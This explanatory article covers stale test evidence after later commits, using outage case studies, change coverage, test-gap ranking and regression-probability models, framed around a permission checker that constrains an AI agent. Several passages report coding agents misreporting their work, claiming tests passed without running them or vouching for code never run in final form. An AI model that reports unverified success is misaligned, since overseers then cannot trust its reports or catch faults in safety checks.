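# Stale test evidence in fast-changing safety-critical software: what an old pass supports after later commits

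## What a passing test establishes, and how it goes out of date

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and passes if the outcome matches what the developers expect. The developers then keep changing the program, many times a day in a busy project, while people still cite the recorded pass in release decisions and safety reviews. Test evidence is stale when something the result depended on has changed since the run, or when nobody can any longer rule out such a change. Engineers have long dealt with this problem in aircraft, railways and medical devices. It now also arises for constraint software, the programs that limit or watch what an AI system does: sandboxes (closed environments where the system can run code without reaching anything outside), permission checks, filters, monitors and shutdown controls.

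### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. More than 8 million Windows machines crashed, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

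The update contained configuration data and no new program code. CrowdStrike tests the sensor's code at length and releases it in stages, but between releases it sends out small configuration files that set the behaviour the sensor looks for. Each entry in such a file fills in a form that the code already defines. CrowdStrike (2024) calls the blank form a Template Type and a completed one a Template Instance. The Template Type at issue was for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. It arrived with a new sensor version at the end of February and passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike sent out one Template Instance that day and three more in April, and all of them worked.

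Two more files followed on 19 July. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three grounds for releasing them: the testing done before the first deployment in March, trust in the Content Validator (a program that checks such files before release), and the success of the earlier deployments. A test more than four months old was therefore part of the justification for releasing content that did not exist when the test ran.

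CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what the March test missed. The form had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. If the sensor tried to look up the missing value, it would read memory past the end of its list, and because part of the sensor runs inside the core of Windows, that error would crash the whole machine. This lookup never happened during testing. The automated tests were a fixed set of twelve cases, and in all of them field 21 held a wildcard, a criterion that matches anything and so needs no value to compare. The completed forms of March and April also had a wildcard there, but one of the two July forms did not. The Content Validator let that form through because it was also designed on the assumption that the sensor's code would supply 21 values.

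The fault was already in the sensor on 5 March, but the twelve test cases never reached the faulty lookup, so running them again on the morning of 19 July would almost certainly have produced the same pass. The content released in July also differed from the content CrowdStrike had tested in March. The company has since addressed both problems. Its tests now try a specific criterion in every field, and it tests every new Template Instance separately instead of relying on the first one's pass. Delta alleges in its lawsuit that a trial on one computer would have exposed the error. A Georgia judge has only allowed Delta to try to prove this, but the root cause analysis lends the claim some support, since the crash came at the next relevant notification from Windows after the update.

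A CrowdStrike executive said in CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* that the company now treats content updates as code. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a system that releases these updates to progressively larger groups of customers.

### Commits, gates and an invented example

Programmers store a program's history as a series of commits. A commit is a recorded change, or a small bundle of changes, with its own identifier, and each one produces a new version. A gate is a fixed set of checks that a version must pass before people merge it into the main line of development, release it or rely on it. A regression is a change that breaks previously correct behaviour. The CrowdStrike fault was not a regression, since field 21 had never worked. Qualification evidence is the recorded results of tests, analyses or proofs offered to show that a version meets its stated safety requirements.

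An invented example, with made-up figures, illustrates these terms. A company lets an AI agent work on its computers, and a permission checker decides which commands the agent may run.

The checker's gate has 1,200 tests. The last executed gate, the most recent run of the full set, was 12 days ago, and every test passed. Developers have since added 180 commits, which make up the commit gap between the version that passed and the current commit. Thirty of them touch safety-relevant directories, which hold the code on which the checker's safety depends. Across all 180 commits, 90 functions have changed. Developers run smaller sets of tests as they work, and those runs have executed 36 of the 90 functions since each was last changed, a change coverage of 40 percent. No test has executed the other 54 in their present form.

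Suppose someone writes in a safety review that the permission checker passes all 1,200 tests. Because the sentence is in the present tense, readers will assume it describes the version guarding the agent today. The evidence shows only that a version from 12 days and 180 commits ago passed the tests. Applying that result to today's version requires an argument about what happened in between, and the review contains none.

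### What a pass is about

A pass applies to one combination of code, tests, library versions, configuration, machine and operating system. If any of these changes, the result remains true of the old combination, but the new one is, strictly speaking, untested.

People expect this of code, but changes to configuration and environment surprise them more often. One example is the outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. According to Cloudflare (2025), the trigger was outside the proxy, the software that routes its customers' traffic. Engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see an additional set of tables. A query that listed the inputs for a bot-detection model did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicates, and the file built from its results doubled in size. The new file exceeded the proxy's limit of 200 inputs,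 which was far above the 60 or so in normal use, and the proxy crashed.

Cloudflare's engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, and the system rebuilt the file every five minutes. For a while it alternated between good and bad files, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed as the files changed. The same proxy code worked or failed depending on which part of the database answered the query, so comparing two versions of the proxy could not have revealed the problem.

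Dependencies can also alter what a pass means when nobody has edited the program or the test. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in their paper on *RTj*, a tool that looks for defective tests in Java projects, describe a test that runs one set of assertions (the statements that compare actual with expected results) on Java 9 and another on other versions. After an upgrade to Java 9, the test may well still pass, but it will have checked something different.

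Certification has the same limit. CrowdStrike puts each Windows release of its sensor through a Microsoft certification programme, and says the sensor runs those tests with the newest configuration files available at the time. Every configuration file released later creates a combination that the certification run did not include.

The tests are also part of the combination. A developer who changes a program's behaviour should update its tests, but may not. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) turns this situation into a benchmark for coding agents. The benchmark applies everything in a real commit except the changes to test files, and the agent has to find and update the tests that the commit affects. In the permission checker, a commit might add support for a new kind of command. All 1,200 old tests could pass on the new version without covering the new command.

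Elapsed time is not on this list and mostly does not belong there, because code does not wear out. *Knowledge as Code* (2026), a study of what coding agents write down about the systems they work on, concludes that things change for specific reasons, such as an upgrade, and do not decay gradually. Of 41 repositories written by agents, the study could find a test command in eight. Five of those ran their tests and passed, up to seven weeks after the last commit, and none failed. The sample is tiny and the test suites were small, but the result fits that conclusion. A test that reads the clock or needs a certificate with an expiry date is a partial exception, because the date is part of its environment. The 12 days in the permission-checker example therefore matter only because of the 180 commits and whatever else changed on the machines during that time.

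A test's footprint is everything its outcome depended on. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) notes that software build tools already reuse old results on this basis, as long as the inputs and dependencies stay the same.

### Stale, too weak, or never run

People who discover that they relied on a bad test result tend to call it out of date, though it often had a different fault that needs a different remedy.

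Test evidence is stale when the check ran and exercised the right behaviour, but something in the combination has since changed. The remedy is to run the check again or show that the change could not have affected its result. A single edit can make evidence stale. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In four of the six unsupported reports in that part of the benchmark, an agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

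Unlike stale evidence, evidence that was always too weak can't be fixed by running the check again, because the check will only pass again. CrowdStrike's wildcard is one example, and a Google Cloud outage in June 2025 is another. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Google's incident report, according to which new code went out region by region from 29 May, but the part that later failed never ran during this rollout because it needed a policy change to trigger it. That change came on 12 June, so the two weeks of quiet operation before it were evidence only about everything around the failing code. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google believes that a feature flag, a switch for turning new code on gradually, would have exposed the problem in staging, before it reached customers.

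A single test can also have this weakness. Martinez and colleagues searched 67 popular Java projects for "rotten green" tests, which pass although at least one of their assertions never executes. They found 427 in 26 of the projects. One such test goes through a list and checks each item, but the list is always empty, so the test checks nothing and passes. The survey is from 2019 and does not give a current rate, but tests can still pass in this way. For coding agents, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that a passing last test run was not associated with fewer silent misses. One likely reason is that the tests did not reach the errors, although the lack of an association does not establish that.

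A record can also show a success for a check that never ran. On GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code, a project can require certain checks to pass before anyone merges a change. GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job has the status "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the check is required. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, when one job fails, the jobs that depend on it are skipped and report no failure, so a change that needed them may still be merged. CircleCI, which runs such checks for customers, had also planned to report skipped jobs as successes. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that the company dropped the plan so that required checks must actually run.

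Coding agents are another source of reported checks that were never run, since they write reports on their own work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' closing messages with their command logs and counts the runs in which an agent claims that tests passed without having run any. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Overstated success made up 69.3 percent of those cases. Because the sample includes only admitted cases, this figure doesn't measure how often agents overstate their results.

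Any of these faults could exist despite the permission checker's 1,200 recorded passes. If one of the 180 commits rewrote the function that splits a command into its parts, the earlier test results for that function are stale. If no test ever tried a forbidden command inside a permitted one, the gate was too weak 12 days ago and still is. If 40 of the tests were in a job that the system skipped, the count of 1,200 was wrong from the start. A fresh run of the gate would fix the staleness but not the missing test, and it would help with the skipped job only if somebody noticed the skipping.

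### Why stale evidence is not false evidence

The current version of the permission checker may still be sound, but we can no longer infer that directly from the old test run.

In *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, Anand (2026) measured how often a passing test stops holding. Anand took tests that passed at one commit in 23 Python libraries and ran the same assertions against the code of the next commit. Of 10,369 passing results, 184 (1.8 percent) no longer held. Anand chose commits that deleted many assertions from the test files, because those were the most likely to contain a change in behaviour, so the sample does not represent typical commits.

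He also tried pytest-testmon, a tool that records which lines of code each test executes and selects the tests that a change could affect. After adjusting for how rare failures were in the full set, he found that only about one in 27 of the selected tests no longer passed, so most tests would still pass after a change to the code they run.

These figures come from a single-author preprint and do not transfer directly to the permission checker. Anand followed each claim across one commit, whereas the checker has had 180. The libraries also run their tests before accepting a change, so most accidental breakage that the tests could detect had already been filtered out. Of the 1,005 tests Anand examined that developers had left unedited, none had started to fail. The 184 came from commits in which developers deliberately changed the behaviour and rewrote the test to match. The permission checker's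 full gate has not run for 12 days, so regressions that it would have caught may still be in the code. A low average is also not very reassuring for a permission checker, because the one test in 1,200 that would now fail could be the one that guards against the agent deleting the company's backups.

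## Measuring how much has changed since the last full test run

Measuring the commit gap requires knowing which commit the gate last ran on, which is often harder to establish than it sounds. People tend to record a date or a branch name, but a name such as "main" refers to a different version after every merge. Some test services temporarily merge a proposed change with the main line and test the result, which may never appear in the project's history. An engineer may also run the tests on code that includes uncommitted edits.

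The commit gap also depends on whether every check ran. If the system skipped some of the permission checker's tests 12 days ago, the last full run was earlier, and the gap is more than 180 commits.

### What a run record has to contain

A later reader can only settle these points if the record of the run includes:

- the full commit hash, which is the identifier that Git, the standard version control program, computes from a version's files and history, and a note of any uncommitted edits
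- the version of the tests, if developers keep them in a separate repository
- the environment, including the operating system, library versions, configuration and data files
- the name of every test in the gate, with the skipped ones marked as skipped
- the result of each test and the number of attempts it took
- the time at which the run started and ended

Common formats cover this list unevenly. In the *Test* conventions of OpenTelemetry, a project that sets standard names for monitoring data, a whole suite can be marked skipped, aborted or timed out, but the only listed results for a single test are pass and fail. The build tool Bazel keeps more detail. According to Aspect's *TestSummary* documentation, its summaries include the number of attempts and a count of cached results, which are reused from earlier runs without executing the test again.

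The program that runs the tests should also write the record. The test runner tmt lets a test supply its own results file, but then overwrites the entries that identify the test and the machine to make sure they are correct. This precaution matters more when a coding agent does the work, because agents sometimes report test runs that never happened.

### Binding a result to a commit

Anyone can edit an ordinary record or attach it to the wrong version. A signed attestation makes both easier to detect. The service that ran the tests signs a statement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed since.

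The in-toto project maintains a format for such statements, though it describes the framework as still under development. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject (the software it concerns) and a predicate (the claim itself). Each item in the subject has a digest, a short code computed from the item's content that changes when the content changes. Verifiers match subjects only by digest. The in-toto Go library accepts a Git commit hash as a digest, so a signed test result can identify the exact commit that passed.

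For the permission checker, the subject would be the commit from 12 days ago. A reader of the safety review could compare its hash with that of the current commit and see that they differ. The hashes would have differed after the first of the 180 commits, even if that commit only corrected a comment. The comparison therefore shows that the result belongs to another version, but not how much the two versions differ. Some projects similarly cancel a reviewer's approval when new commits arrive.

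The library also accepts the hash of a Git tree, which covers a version's files but not its history. If developers undo all their changes, the commit hash will still be new, but the tree hash will return to its old value. A team that recorded the tree hash can then tell that the files are the ones it tested. When a subject lists several digests, a match on any one of them is enough. The library's list of methods includes MD5, an old one that attackers can defeat, so the verifier has to decide in advance which methods to accept.

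The claim itself may still be incomplete. Version 0 of in-toto's test-result format has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web link, and the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings, but none for skipped tests or the time of the run. A team could put that information behind the link or define its own predicate, but a verifier who sees only the standard fields can't tell a skipped test from one that never existed.

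A signed test result for a commit also doesn't show that the program now guarding the agent was built from that commit. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, addresses this. The current version, 1.2, added requirements for how organisations write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). The specification also covers provenance, a record of how and from what sources a build service made a program. Lewis, a software engineer, shows a GitHub attestation that identifies the source commit by its hash. If a signed test result contains the same hash, a verifier can connect the finished program to the tests.

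One use that SLSA suggests is making sure that the code in production is the code a team tested and reviewed. Its levels grade protection against tampering, not code quality, so a permission checker could reach the highest build level without ever having blocked a forbidden command. A program's level also does not cover the libraries it depends on. Requirements for detecting tampering with build machines are still a draft, according to SLSA's *Current activities*.

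In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes requiring an AI agent to collect signed statements from independent services before it may put software into production. Each statement has an expiry time, which limits how much can change between the check and the action. The sample statement from the test service contains an identifier for the agent's request, an expiry time, a pass and a coverage figure, but no commit hash. Unless the service itself makes sure that it tested the version the agent is about to release, the statement could be genuine and recent but about different code. The paper acknowledges that a signature cannot show that a statement is true. If someone steals the test service's key, or the service is faulty, the signatures will still be valid. The system is a proof of concept, so there is no record of how it performs in practice.

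### Elapsed time, commits and changed lines

Time elapsed since the last full test run is the easiest measure to take but the least informative, because code does not wear out. It is still a useful reminder of changes that leave no commit in the project, such as an operating system update or a new database setting, which the other measures do not count.

A commit count at least concerns the code. It is the number of commits that the current version includes and the tested version does not. If the gate ran on a side branch, the reverse count matters too, because the tested version may contain a fix that the current one lacks. But a spelling correction and a replacement of the function that interprets commands can each count as one commit. Some teams also combine all the commits of a change into one when they merge it, so the same 12 days of work might appear as 180 commits in one project and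 25 in another.

gzkit's *Multi-Factor Staleness Classification* sets limits on the commit count for handoff documents, the notes passed from one working session to the next. A document is fresh if no commits have followed it, slightly stale after one to four, stale after five to 19, and very stale after 20 or more. The scheme has similar scales for age and the number of changed files, and it also checks whether the branches have diverged. The overall grade is the worst of the four, and a person must verify any document graded stale or very stale.

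Under these rules, the permission checker's evidence would be very stale on two factors, since it also reaches the seven-day limit for age. A run from this morning followed by four small commits would be only slightly stale and need no human check, even if one of those commits had switched off the protection against deleting backups. The project gives reasons for including each factor but no data to support the cut-offs, which it designed for notes, not test results. If the number of commits is unknown, a document counts as fresh on that factor. That rule would be dangerous in a safety gate, because test evidence is stale by definition when nobody can check its footprint.

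Counting changed lines accounts for the size of commits. The count can add up the lines changed in every commit, which measures how much work was done, or compare the tested version directly with the current one. The direct comparison suits this purpose better because it leaves out edits that were later undone. Both methods count all lines equally. Reformatting a file may change thousands of lines without affecting behaviour, while changing the checker's default answer from "deny" to "allow" may take a single line. Upgrading a library can also be a one-line edit, even though it may bring in thousands of lines of other people's code.

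### Commits that touch safety-relevant paths

In the permission checker, 30 of the 180 commits change files in safety-relevant directories. This count is more informative than the total because it reflects somebody's knowledge of what the code does. Reviewers with limited time should probably start with those 30.

The other 150 may still matter. The function that the checker uses to split commands could be in a general-purpose directory, and the checker's list of forbidden commands could be in a separate repository. The Cloudflare outage began with a change to database permissions, which no list of directories in the proxy's code would have included. Such lists also need maintenance. If developers move a check to a new directory and nobody adds that directory to the list, the number of safety-relevant commits will fall even though the risk has not.

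### Change coverage and test gaps

All these measures describe the changes without considering any tests that have run since. Between full gates, though, developers usually run smaller sets of tests, and those runs provide some evidence about the new code. Eder, Hauptmann and colleagues, in *Did We Test Our Changes?*, a study from 2013, proposed a simple way to take them into account:

change coverage = changed functions that a test has executed since their latest change ÷ all changed functions

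To calculate change coverage, a team needs the version history, which shows what changed and when, and a profiler, a tool that records which functions run during a test. Tests have run 36 of the permission checker's 90 changed functions in their latest form, so its change coverage is 36 ÷ 90 = 0.40. The other 54 functions are its test gaps. If a test runs a function on Monday and a developer edits it on Tuesday, the function is a test gap again.

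*Prioritizing Test Gaps by Risk in Industrial Practice* (Haas, Sailer and colleagues, 2025) defines "executed" very generously, counting a function as tested if a test has run at least one of its lines since the latest change. Suppose a developer rewrites the function that decides whether a command may run. Its first line rejects empty commands, and the next 40 lines handle all others. A test that submits an empty command executes the first line and gets the expected refusal. The function then no longer counts as a test gap, even though none of the other 40 lines has run.

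Even a test that runs all 40 lines may show little. It might try only harmless commands, or it might call the function without checking the answer, like the "rotten green" tests that Martinez and colleagues found. Haas and colleagues say their definition is meant to find functions that no test has touched, not to measure whether testing was sufficient. They argue that finer measures, such as the share of individual statements executed, take more effort than they are worth when the aim is an overview of a large business system. For a small permission checker that controls what an agent can do to a company's backups, the extra detail may well be worth the effort.

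The percentage can also mislead, because it gives every function equal weight. Tests for 45 simple functions would raise the checker's change coverage from 0.40 to 0.90. Nine gaps would remain, and all nine could be in the code that handles deletions. It is better to publish the list of gaps next to the percentage.

Change coverage also leaves out functions whose text has not changed. If a developer alters how one function represents a file name, another function that compares file names may fail without appearing among the 90. Changes to configuration and data are also left out because they don't alter the text of any function. A change coverage of 1.00 therefore means only that some test has run at least part of every changed function, not that the 1,200 tests of the gate would pass again.

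### What happened to untested changes in one business system

Eder and colleagues tested the measure on a system of about 340,000 lines at the insurer Munich Re. Developers and testers worked in different organisations in Germany and India, so testers could easily miss changes. The study followed two releases over 14 months. Before each release, testers ran a set of 65 system tests three times. About 15 percent of the system's roughly 22,000 methods (functions that belong to a class) changed before each release. The tests executed only 44 percent of the changed methods in the first release and 45 percent in the second. The paper's discussion gives conflicting figures, but the fix rates in its results agree with 44 and 45 percent.

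The researchers then counted the fixes that developers made while each release was in use, and found 33. Company rules allowed such fixes only for severe bugs. The table shows how the fixes were distributed. The rates for unchanged methods follow from the paper's other figures.

| Methods | Fixes, release 1 | Fix rate | Fixes, release 2 | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, not tested since | 10 | 0.53% | 4 | 0.21% |
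| Changed, then tested | 5 | 0.34% | 3 | 0.19% |
| Unchanged, not tested | 8 | about 0.14% | 3 | about 0.05% |
| Unchanged, tested | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| All methods | 23 | 0.10% | 10 | 0.04% |

People cite this study for the finding that untested changes are about five times as likely to need a fix. That is correct relative to the average method, but most methods had not changed at all. Comparing untested changes with tested ones shows what testing adds, and that ratio was only about 1.6 in the first release and 1.1 in the second.

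Even that small difference could be chance. Twenty-two of the fixes were in changed methods. Slightly more than half of the changed methods were untested, so if testing had made no difference, about 12 of those fixes should have been in untested methods, and 14 were. The two groups also differed in other ways, since the 65 tests covered the system's main functions and there were very few tests for new features.

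The study is better evidence that changed code deserves attention than that a test run makes it safe. The last two kinds of method in the table look more favourable to testing, because unchanged methods that tests had executed needed no fixes. But the system had been in use for nine years, and its main functions are presumably also the ones users had exercised most, so long use may have exposed their bugs years earlier. The authors also say that they found too few bugs to generalise.

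Eder and colleagues also showed their results to developers and testers working on releases in progress. In one case, the list of untested methods led the developers to a change nobody had tested in how a calculation processed Excel sheets. The team re-ran some existing tests and wrote new ones. Finding specific work that somebody forgot is probably the most reliable use of change coverage, whatever the coverage figure may predict.

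### Ranking test gaps by risk

A large system can have thousands of test gaps, too many for anyone to examine before a release. Haas and colleagues built a tool called TestGapRadar that puts them in order of estimated risk. It takes 12 measurements of each changed function, rescales them so that they are comparable within the batch, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

risk score = sum of (weight × rescaled measurement)

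New critical warnings from a program that scans code for likely mistakes have the highest weight, 4. Changed lines, added complexity and centrality each have a weight of 2. Centrality reflects how many other functions depend on a given function and how important those functions are. The tool calculates it with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages.

Suppose the permission checker's command-splitting function scores 1 for centrality, 0.3 for changed lines, 0.2 for added complexity and 0 for everything else. Its risk score is 2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.0. A little-used reporting function with the longest rewrite in the batch might score 0.1, 1 and 0.3 on the same three measures, for a risk score of 0.2 + 2 + 0.6 = 2.8. The tool would rank the command splitter first, although a count of changed lines alone would rank it well behind.

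Some measurements lower the score. The tool treats a function as less risky if it was changed together with very many others, because such changes in the insurers' systems were usually refactorings, which are meant to restructure code without altering what it does. The deduction is tiny at 50 functions and reaches its maximum at 100. Haas and colleagues checked by hand that only refactorings received high values. The rule could easily fail elsewhere, since a coding agent can rewrite 100 functions in one session and change the behaviour of many of them.

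The researchers set the weights by hand, using older reviews from Munich Re, and then tested the tool on 31 reviews from 2023. These covered eight systems of 100,000 to 1.9 million lines of code at two German insurers, Munich Re and LV 1871. In each review, outside quality engineers had examined the open test gaps and identified those that developers ought to close. They had flagged 181 of 2,039 gaps as risky.

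The median position of the flagged gaps was 0.35, where 0 is the top of the list and 1 the bottom, compared with 0.52 for the other gaps and 0.5 for a random order. The paper's abstract puts the flagged gaps at the 30th percentile, but in the detailed analysis the median reached 0.30 only after the researchers doubled the most influential weights and scored the result on the same reviews. The ranking was no better than chance in three of the 31 reviews.

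The tool does better than random, but a median of 0.35 means half of the flagged gaps were further down the list than that. A team that tested only the top third would have left about half of the flagged gaps open. That may be acceptable for an insurer's office software if the alternative is picking gaps at random, but it is a poor basis for ignoring the lower two thirds of a permission checker's gaps.

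The study also compares the tool with expert opinion, and nobody checked whether the flagged gaps contained more defects than the others. The experts flagged 59 of 77 gaps in one system and five of 622 in another, a difference that may be due as much to how they wrote their reviews as to the code. The paper discloses that they worked for the same company as some of its authors. The number of changed lines matched the experts' labels most closely, but alone it explained only about 19 percent of the variation in them. The experts were evidently using knowledge that none of the 12 measurements captures.

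Interviews with the six engineers who wrote the reviews suggest what the tool can add. In two of eight interviews, an engineer changed their own ordering after learning how central a function was, which is hard to see for someone who did not write the code. All six still wanted an expert to make the final decision. Some risks they mentioned depend on how people use a system or on the business it serves, which the source code does not show.

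An expert would be especially important for constraint software, because centrality can be misleading there. A shutdown routine that only one emergency procedure calls may have few connections to the rest of the program, which would lower its score. The scores are also relative to the batch, so even the lowest-ranked gap may be unsafe to leave open. With 54 gaps, the permission checker's developers could examine all of them and use the ranking to decide where to start.

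## Estimating the chance that later commits broke something

A team can use a ranking of test gaps to decide where to look first, but not to estimate the chance that any of the changes broke something. A reviewer deciding whether to rely on a 12-day-old pass needs at least a rough idea of that chance.

### The simplest model

Suppose each commit introduces a regression with probability p, regardless of what the other commits do. One commit is then harmless with probability 1 − p, two commits are both harmless with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n commits are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

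chance of at least one regression = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to the permission checker. The values of p are assumptions for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| Assumed p | All 180 commits | 30 safety-relevant commits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 59% | 14% |
| 2% | 97% | 45% |

Even a small probability p that a commit causes a regression adds up quickly. If p is 0.5 percent, at least one regression is more likely than not after 139 commits. If p is 2 percent, it takes only 35. Because the result depends so heavily on p, a team that guesses p can get almost any answer it wants.

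The formula also doesn't account for severity. A misspelt error message and a checker that lets the agent delete backups each count as one regression, unless the team excludes minor faults when measuring p.

### How the assumptions distort the estimate

Real commits are not independent, because developers often build a feature over several commits and one misunderstanding can break all of them. Suppose the 180 commits form 45 groups of four, and each group is either entirely sound or entirely broken. With p still at 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one regression is 1 − 0.995^45, or 20 percent instead of 59. The expected number of bad commits is 0.9 in both cases, so when commits are clustered, the simple model overestimates the chance that anything is broken and underestimates how much is broken when something is.

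There is some evidence that failures cluster in time. *Empirical Derivations from an Evolving Test Suite* (Ruohonen and Tiwari, 2025) followed the tests of the NetBSD operating system from the early 2010s to late 2025. Failures were stable overall but more frequent in some shorter periods. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs open-source programs on generated inputs to make them fail, a technique called fuzzing. Bugs often turned up in large spikes. Some of those spikes may reflect changes in the fuzzing rather than in the programs, so this is weaker evidence about when developers introduced the bugs. If the permission checker's 12 days fall in a period when failures are more frequent, an estimate based on the long-run average will be too low.

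Two commits that are harmless on their own can also cause a failure when combined, for example if one changes a data format that the other relies on. A team that measures p by testing each commit on its own branch will miss these failures and underestimate the risk.

Risk also varies from commit to commit. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a fuzzer for the Linux kernel that concentrates on risky kinds of change, because ordinary regression fuzzing wastes effort on the many harmless ones. Uneven risk has little effect on the formula's result as long as the average is right. If 18 of the 180 commits each had a 5 percent chance of causing a regression and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.5 percent, and the overall chance would rise only from 59.4 to 60.3 percent. Using an average from a different kind of work is a more serious mistake. A rate measured during a year of small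 corrections will be too low for a fortnight in which someone rewrote the command splitter.

The model also does not account for repairs. It gives the chance that a regression entered the code at some point between the old pass and the current commit, but the safety review is about the current commit, and developers may have fixed the regression by then. In *T-Evos*, Chen, Chen and Wang ran the tests of 12 Java projects on 8,093 commits, one test at a time. On average, more than 75 percent of the failures that developers resolved were gone within a day, and about 5 percent lasted more than a week.

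For example, if the permission checker receives 15 commits a day and p is 0.5 percent, the chance that the current version contains a regression is about 59 percent without repairs. With repairs, the chance falls to about 19 percent if every regression from the last day is still present, along with a quarter of those between one and seven days old and 5 percent of the older ones.

That correction is probably too large for the permission checker. Developers can quickly fix only the failures they notice, and *T-Evos* covers only failures that a test exposed. A regression that only the checker's full gate would reveal is likely still in the code. Repair times also vary by project, and in two of the 12, gson and junit4, about a quarter of the failures lasted more than a week. A test that passes again doesn't always mean that someone repaired the program, because in 14 percent of cases developers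 had changed only test files.

The 14 percent estimate for the 30 safety-relevant commits also assumes that the other 150 cannot affect safety. If each of those had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking safety behaviour, the estimate would rise to 26 percent. However, a regression in a safety directory does not necessarily make the checker less safe. If the checker starts to refuse a harmless command, for example, the backups are not in danger. To estimate the chance of a safety failure, a team needs to count only regressions that weaken a protection, wherever they occur in the code.

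### What the published rates count

It would be convenient to take p from the research literature, but most published figures measure something else.

*T-Evos* comes close because it covers each project's history commit by commit. Chen and colleagues report that 2,724 of the 8,093 commits, or 34 percent, had at least one failing test. (Their figures for each project add up to only 2,549, or 31 percent.) That share is far too high to use as p, because a failure that developers leave unrepaired for 20 commits counts 20 times, and because the researchers classed 56 percent of the failures as flaky, meaning the test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code.

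A better starting point is the 821 new failures that were not flaky, or about ten per 100 commits. This rate is probably also higher than p, because it counts tests, and a single bad commit can break dozens of them. Some of the failures were not regressions. In the project fastjson, more than 60 percent of the changes that introduced a failure added new test files linked to reported bugs. Such a test may fail because of a fault that already existed.

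The method for removing flaky failures creates an error in the opposite direction. The researchers called a failure flaky if the failing test did not execute any changed code. A real failure caused by a new configuration file or library version could easily meet that definition and be left out of the count. The Cloudflare outage shows how serious such failures can be.

The differences between projects are more useful to a safety reviewer than the average. The mathematics library commons-math had two new failures in 551 commits (0.4 per 100), while the compression library commons-compress had 192 in 337 (57 per 100). Both are Java libraries studied in the same way, so a team has little reason to expect the average to fit its own project.

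Research on predicting which commits will cause defects usually relies on labels from a method called SZZ. SZZ finds commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "crash", then labels as bug-inducing the earlier commits that last changed the lines each fix altered. The resulting rate of bug-inducing commits includes faults in entirely new features, which are not regressions because nothing worked before. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found and fixed. For example, SZZ could not have flagged the commit behind CrowdStrike's field 21 fault until a fix existed, after the July outage.

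Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, found that 77 percent of about 23,000 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz were regressions. They counted a bug as a regression if they could identify the commit that introduced it, which is broader than breaking something that used to work. The paper reports that the share rises the longer a project has been in OSS-Fuzz, from 20 percent for the first bug to 92 percent after a few hundred reports, because the early reports clear out most of the old bugs.

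The 77 percent is the chance that a known bug came from an identifiable commit, whereas p is the chance that a commit causes a bug. Converting one to the other requires the number of commits. The same study found that, after an initial burst, projects settle at three to four bug reports a week. That would be roughly three reports per 100 commits for a project with 105 commits a week, the permission checker's pace, and 0.3 for a project with ten times as many commits. Fuzzing is also best at finding crashes and similar faults. A permission checker that wrongly answers "allow" does not crash, so a fuzzer would miss the error unless someone had specified which answers were wrong.

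The other figure comes from the US Food and Drug Administration, which analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that 192 of the 242, or 79 percent, were due to defects introduced when manufacturers changed the software after its initial production and distribution. This is good evidence that a device's original validation does not protect it against later changes. The rate per change cannot be calculated, because the guidance does not give the number of changes manufacturers made. If they made 10,000, about 2 percent led to a recall, and if they made a million, about 0.02 percent did. The data are also nearly 30 years old and exclude problems that were not serious enough to prompt a recall.

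### Commits written by AI agents

Coding agents now write many of the commits in a typical gap, so a rate from before their use may no longer apply. Several 2026 studies compare agents with human developers. Most use pull requests, proposed changes that can contain several commits and that someone usually reviews before merging.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared revert rates for individual commits. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) counted potential breaking changes, which could stop code that depends on them from working.

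| Study | What it counts | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a revert within 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits | Claude Code 1.1% | 1.6% |
| | | Aider 0.17% | 0.90% |
| | | OpenHands 1.38% | 1.03% |
| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | Patches with a potential breaking change | 3.45% | 7.40% |
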